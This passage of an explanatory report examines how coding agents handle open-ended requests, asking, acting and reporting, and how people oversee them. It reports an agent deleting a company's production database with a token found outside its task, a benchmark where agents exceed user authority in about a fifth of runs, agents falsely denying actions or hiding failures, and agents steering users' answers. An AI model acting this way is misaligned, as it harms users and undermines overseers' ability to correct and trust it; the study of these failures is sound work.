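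- **The safer bet** has an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- **The riskier bet** has a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When people had to choose between them, about half took each. They also had to state the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. These people preferred one bet when choosing and the other when pricing, so neither answer can simply be read as what they really wanted.

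Slovic attributes the reversals to people giving more weight to whatever matches the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so a request for a price draws attention to the 79 chips, while people making a choice give more weight to the odds. In support of this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which match a price less directly.

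People also reverse their preferences when no risk is involved. In one experiment, 74% chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years. But when asked for the smallest immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each, 75% named a higher amount for the $2,500.

The form of a question could steer the developer in the same way. If the agent asks whether the folder is worth the 60 gigabytes it takes up, she will probably think about disk space rather than the faults the videos might show. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents and their users, so it is a modest extrapolation from experiments on bets and payments.

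Economists resisted these findings because standard theories assume people have settled preferences that don't depend on how anyone asks. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the result, with stronger incentives and with economists in charge, and found that the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated the reversals, but only in experimental markets where people repeatedly faced the same kind of decision, saw the outcomes and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

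That exception suggests whose answers an agent can rely on. A developer who has managed the server for years has probably learned how she feels about old log files by sometimes deleting one and regretting it. She has no such experience with the recordings and won't get much, because nobody tells her afterwards what a deleted video would have shown.

The two bets were also equally valuable on average. If one had been plainly better, the form of the question would presumably have mattered much less. For example, no wording is likely to persuade the developer to delete the source code. Wording has the most influence when the choice is close, and many of the choices her request leaves open will be close.

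The options offered with a question matter as well as its wording. In an example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the agent pauses to confirm how the user wants to work and presents a set of options. CLARITI's examples suggest that listing options makes a question easier to answer, but it also lets the agent decide what is on the list. If the agent offers only "delete the recordings" and "cancel the release", the developer will probably choose to delete them and may never think of the online storage, which she would have liked best.

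Training can bias an agent towards reading a request in a way that lets it finish the job. The same training could also bias how the agent words a question and which options it offers. If the agent steers the user's answer, it gets only nominal permission, because the user has mostly agreed to the agent's own view of the matter.

### What a fair question would include

Asking can still be useful when the developer has no view. She is still the person entitled to decide, and a preference that she builds from good materials can be a good one. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, took this approach to surveys that ask people to put a value on parts of the natural world, for which most people have no figure in mind. They proposed using decision analysis to help people structure their values, which broadly means dividing a hard choice into separate considerations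 and weighing them.

A full analysis of that kind would be absurd for a folder of videos, but an agent can do a small version of it in one message. Zheng and colleagues' experiment provides a good model. Each of their questions offered two options and stated a benefit and a drawback of both. For the recordings, the message might read:

> Tonight's release needs 40 GB more than the server has free. The largest folder left holds 60 GB of screen recordings from test runs. An update to the testing tool turned on recording last month. The recordings are the only record of what last month's failed tests looked like, and nobody can make them again. Here are two of them to look at. Deleting the recordings would let the release run, but the record would be gone for good. Moving them to the team's online storage would also let the release run, but the team would pay for the storage. Leaving them where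 they are would lose nothing, but the release would fail. You can also suggest something else or say you're not sure yet. The release starts at midnight, and without an answer by then, the recordings will stay where they are.

The message describes the recordings both as clutter and as evidence, so neither description alone shapes her answer. Every option has a drawback, including the ones that let the agent finish. The message says what will happen if she doesn't reply, which a busy person needs to know to decide whether to spend time on the question. It also lets her say that she isn't sure. Without that option, someone with no view will usually pick something, and the agent will mistake the choice for a settled preference.

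The agent could add a recommendation, and many developers would want one. A recommendation saves effort, but it most influences people whose views are least settled. A reasonable compromise is to put it after the options and give the reason, so the developer can see whether the reason applies to her.

No message can be completely neutral, because the agent has to choose which facts to include and what to put first. A longer message can be more balanced, but that only helps if the user reads it, and they are less likely to read it if it is the tenth that day. An agent should therefore save long questions for choices that are both important and open, and ask a short question, or none, about everything else.

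The agent also has to decide how much to conclude from the reply. If the developer chooses to delete the recordings, the agent has her authority to delete that folder tonight, but it shouldn't conclude that she never wants recordings, because she might choose differently when facing a different problem. If the agent needs a standing rule, it should ask for one separately, preferably after she has made the choice a few times.

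A second question may be worth the interruption before an irreversible deletion. The agent could ask how much she would pay each month to keep the recordings in storage. If she has just chosen to delete them but names a sum well above the actual price, she has reversed her preference much as the gamblers did. The agent should then point out the conflict and leave the recordings alone until she resolves it.

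## Can a wrong guess be caught and undone?

Acting and then reporting protects the developer only if she can undo the act, the report is true, and she reads it. If any of these conditions fails, she is no better off than if she had missed the report. In the daytime example, where the agent put her chance of approving at 80%, moving the recordings was better than asking only if she missed fewer than about 5% of reports. If each condition independently fails 3% of the time, she loses her chance to correct the agent almost 9% of the time.

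### A deletion nobody asked for

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one customers were using. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

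The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found credentials that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups that Railway stored on the same volume. Abdelwahab reprints the command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog.

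Crane doesn't quote the original instruction, but nobody seems to have asked for a deletion. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied, "you never asked me to delete anything". It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume.

The agent also listed rules it had broken, which Crane says are consistent with its actual instructions. One was never to guess. Another was not to run destructive commands in git, the software that tracks changes to code, unless the user explicitly requested them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so it falls outside the wording of that rule, though clearly within its purpose. The rule against guessing does apply, but an agent can follow it only if it notices that it is guessing.

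Crane apparently left several other things unsaid, such as which tokens the agent could use and whether it could delete anything in staging. Ji and colleagues think the user meant the agent to stay in staging but the instruction didn't enforce that limit.

The request ruled out deleting the production database, since everything Crane wanted counted against it. It is less clear whether the request allowed the agent to wipe a staging volume to clear an error. Teams often treat test data as disposable, and Crane may never have considered the question. If the agent's account is right, it thought it was wiping a staging volume, so its worst mistake was about what the command would do, not about what Crane wanted. An agent that moves the developer's recordings because she can always move them back is also relying on an assumption about the system that could be wrong.

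### What undoing it took

Crane caught the mistake quickly and had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but at first there was no way to undo the deletion. Volumes deleted on Railway's website could be restored for 48 hours, but the agent had used the company's API, the interface through which programs give it commands. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

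Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on April 27, and that Railway keeps separate copies off-site in case of disaster. But no agent should count on this kind of recovery, because more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it was possible.

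Recovering the data also didn't undo the disruption that weekend. On Saturday, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Like asking before every action, a delay works even if the agent doesn't notice that its request no longer covers what it's doing, but unlike asking, it doesn't interrupt anyone. Crane similarly concludes that written instructions to an agent can't be the only safeguard and that the services it uses have to enforce limits themselves. On the build server, though, if deleted files stayed on the same disk for two days, deleting the recordings wouldn't free any space for tonight's release.

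Moving the recordings is also riskier than it sounds, because a move is a copy followed by a deletion. If the copy fails halfway and the agent doesn't notice, the deletion destroys half the folder. The agent should therefore check that the copies match the originals before it deletes the originals. It also shouldn't use a token that somebody created for another job. If it can't establish that the developer could reverse the move, it should treat the move as irreversible.

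### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do things their users haven't authorized. The researchers, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, turned 44 documented cases into 286 short tasks and tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, harness and reasoning effort, but telling the models to reason for longer hardly changed the average.

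The researchers defined authority with what they call an authorization contract, which has three parts:

- the user's instruction
- the results that count as completing it
- a list of specific actions that fall outside it

An agent counts as exceeding its authority if it takes at least one action on the list. For example, if a user asks an agent to diagnose a code error and consult a forum, posting to the forum from the user's account is on the list, because the user only authorized the agent to read it. Oversteps that aren't on the list don't count, so the true rate in these runs may be higher.

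These limits are mostly unstated, because the researchers checked that nothing the agent could see revealed them. But they are settled, since a simulated user has a fixed "true intent" and a list of actions to refuse. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether agents respect limits that a request implies. It also includes 118 tasks in which a third party has planted malicious text, which is a different problem.

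Some tasks do resemble indeterminate requests. In one type, the user has conflicting goals and hasn't ranked them. In another, a standing setting contradicts the current instruction. A real user might have no view about such a conflict, but the benchmark's contract already specifies which actions are wrong.

Reviewers can still disagree about whether an agent went beyond a request. In one run, a performer asked an AI agent to send their show dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer marked this as going beyond the request, but the AI model that scored the runs did not. Such disagreements were uncommon, as the two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs that both judged. But a real performer might well have had no view about sharing the venue until somebody asked.

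The results also show how easily a user could miss an overstep. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, almost exactly the overall rate, so a user can't tell from a completed task whether the agent went too far. More than a third of the oversteps were in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm, so nothing would go wrong later to alert the user. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Emily asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions but also deletes a few emails itself. Because they were only promotions, she will probably never know unless she looks or the agent tells her.

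Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only weak evidence for asking, because the simulated user always replied, never got tired and refused every listed action it was told about. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real people are needed before anyone treats the difference as an effect of asking.

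### Whether the report is true

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission for something nobody intended, and one of the agents then falsely denied what it had done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites other research in which agents hid failures by giving unsupported results, substituting different sources or making up files.

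An agent can also give a false report without hiding anything. If the PocketOS agent had reported as soon as it sent its command, it might have written that it had deleted a staging volume, which is what it says it believed, and Crane would have had little reason to hurry.

Even the agent's confession is weaker evidence than it looks. Crane treats it as the agent "on the record", and records can confirm parts of it, such as the command. But they can't confirm that the agent guessed the deletion would be limited to staging. It may never have considered the question, and may have produced a plausible explanation only when asked. Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that an agent's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its actions.

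The remedy is to rely on the agent for as little of the report as possible. A separate program can compare the disk before and after the job and list every file the agent moved, changed or deleted. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking agents' summaries against the raw logs and occasionally giving an agent a task it can't do, such as summarizing a deleted file, to see whether it admits that it failed.

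But a list of changes shows only what the agent did, so the developer still depends on the agent to learn what else it could have done.

### Seeing the choices the agent didn't make

Even a careful reader of an accurate report can miss a choice the agent made. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps against the aquarium's website, finds the price correct and has the agent buy the tickets. The aquarium then adds a surcharge at the door, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The teacher could have corrected the assumption at once, but nothing in the agent's steps showed that it had made a choice.

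The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, tested whether showing people the alternatives helps. They asked 48 people who knew some statistics whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and how size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. Experts had already designed nine defensible ways to analyse the data for each question, and the results ranged from positive to negative.

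Participants stated what they believed, looked at AI-generated results and then stated their belief again. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices that distinguished them. The researchers measured deference to an extreme result as

(belief afterwards − belief before) ÷ (extreme result − belief before).

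A score of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Showing the alternatives lowered the score by 0.28, a standardized effect of −0.63, which the researchers class as very large. People's final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results. They spent 138 seconds longer reviewing the results and rated the material 0.67 points harder on a nine-point scale. Nine analyses seemed to help only a little more than three, though the comparison was too small to be sure.

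The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the single analysis was always the most extreme of the nine, while an agent left to itself will often choose something more typical. The participants were also forming beliefs about facts, not deciding what they wanted. But none of the nine analyses was the correct one, and in that respect the study is closer to an indeterminate request than most of the benchmarks are.

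When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative variable or model. So ending a report with "let me know if you'd have preferred something else" is unlikely to help much unless the report names the alternatives.

### Showing choices while the agent works

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto present Sidecar, a panel beside an agent's chat. While the agent works, instead of afterwards, Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made that the user didn't specify, such as a formula for how many dishes a potluck needs. It also suggests other directions. The user can ask Sidecar questions, but Sidecar can't change the work.

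Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built simple web tools. Without Sidecar, they spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 13% with it. Their median ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, also changed:

| Rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
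| My attention was fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| I considered alternatives I wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants found a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working. One realized that the agent was building a different game from the one they now wanted, and stepped in. Another said that Sidecar revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about", which describes discovering that one's own request had left decisions open.

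The study didn't measure whether people deferred to the agent less, and it can't separate the effect of the list of decisions from the effect of the rest of Sidecar. Many participants also paid more attention to the panel than to the code, so a summary of the agent's choices can distract people from the work.

Not everyone wanted to see every choice. One designer had deliberately left the algorithm behind her sign-up list to the agent and had no interest in it. She would rather have known where the agent got the spacing and the font. An agent that reports every choice, down to the temporary files, will make the few that the developer cares about hard to find.

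### Whether people keep reading

Both experiments suggest that people think harder about an agent's choices when they can see them. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can keep this up. To catch an agent's mistakes, a person has to understand the work and know what the agent is doing. But as the agent takes over more of the work, she practises less and loses track of the details, so she is least prepared when she has to catch a rare and serious mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

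They also worry that if a company trains its agents on users' approval, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agents will learn to write that way. Their reports would then become less useful as users became less able to check them.

Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives the user results to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that she has to follow as they happen. Agents are also changing faster than people can adjust to them.

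The reply is somewhat persuasive, but the evidence for lasting damage is still thin. Their paper is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites is either about other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or based on programmers' descriptions of their own experience. The Claude Code testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is good evidence of fatigue within a session but doesn't show much about whether people lose their skills over months.

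The two experiments can't settle this either, because each participant used a new display for an hour or less. Five of Pu and colleagues' participants said novelty contributed to their engagement. The displays also worked by making people think more, and a tired person is likely to cut back on that first. If every report took an extra 138 seconds, twenty a week would add 46 minutes. A message about one folder should be quicker to read than nine statistical analyses, but the developer might still start skimming by the second week.

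Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. In the University of Washington experiment, two-thirds of participants preferred the display with alternatives, which is mildly encouraging.

To check whether people are still reading, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. On the build server, this would give a rough estimate of how often the developer misses a report, which neither experiment measured. They concede that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance. A developer who knows that some reports contain deliberate errors may also trust the others less.

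Another proposal is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's. This is still possible after the agent has acted, though awkward. The morning message could begin by asking the developer what she would want done with a month of test recordings that nobody can make again, and only then tell her that they are in online storage. If she had no view before, she could form one without seeing what the agent had chosen. This would be tiresome for routine choices, so the agent should save it for those it would have asked her about if she had been awake.
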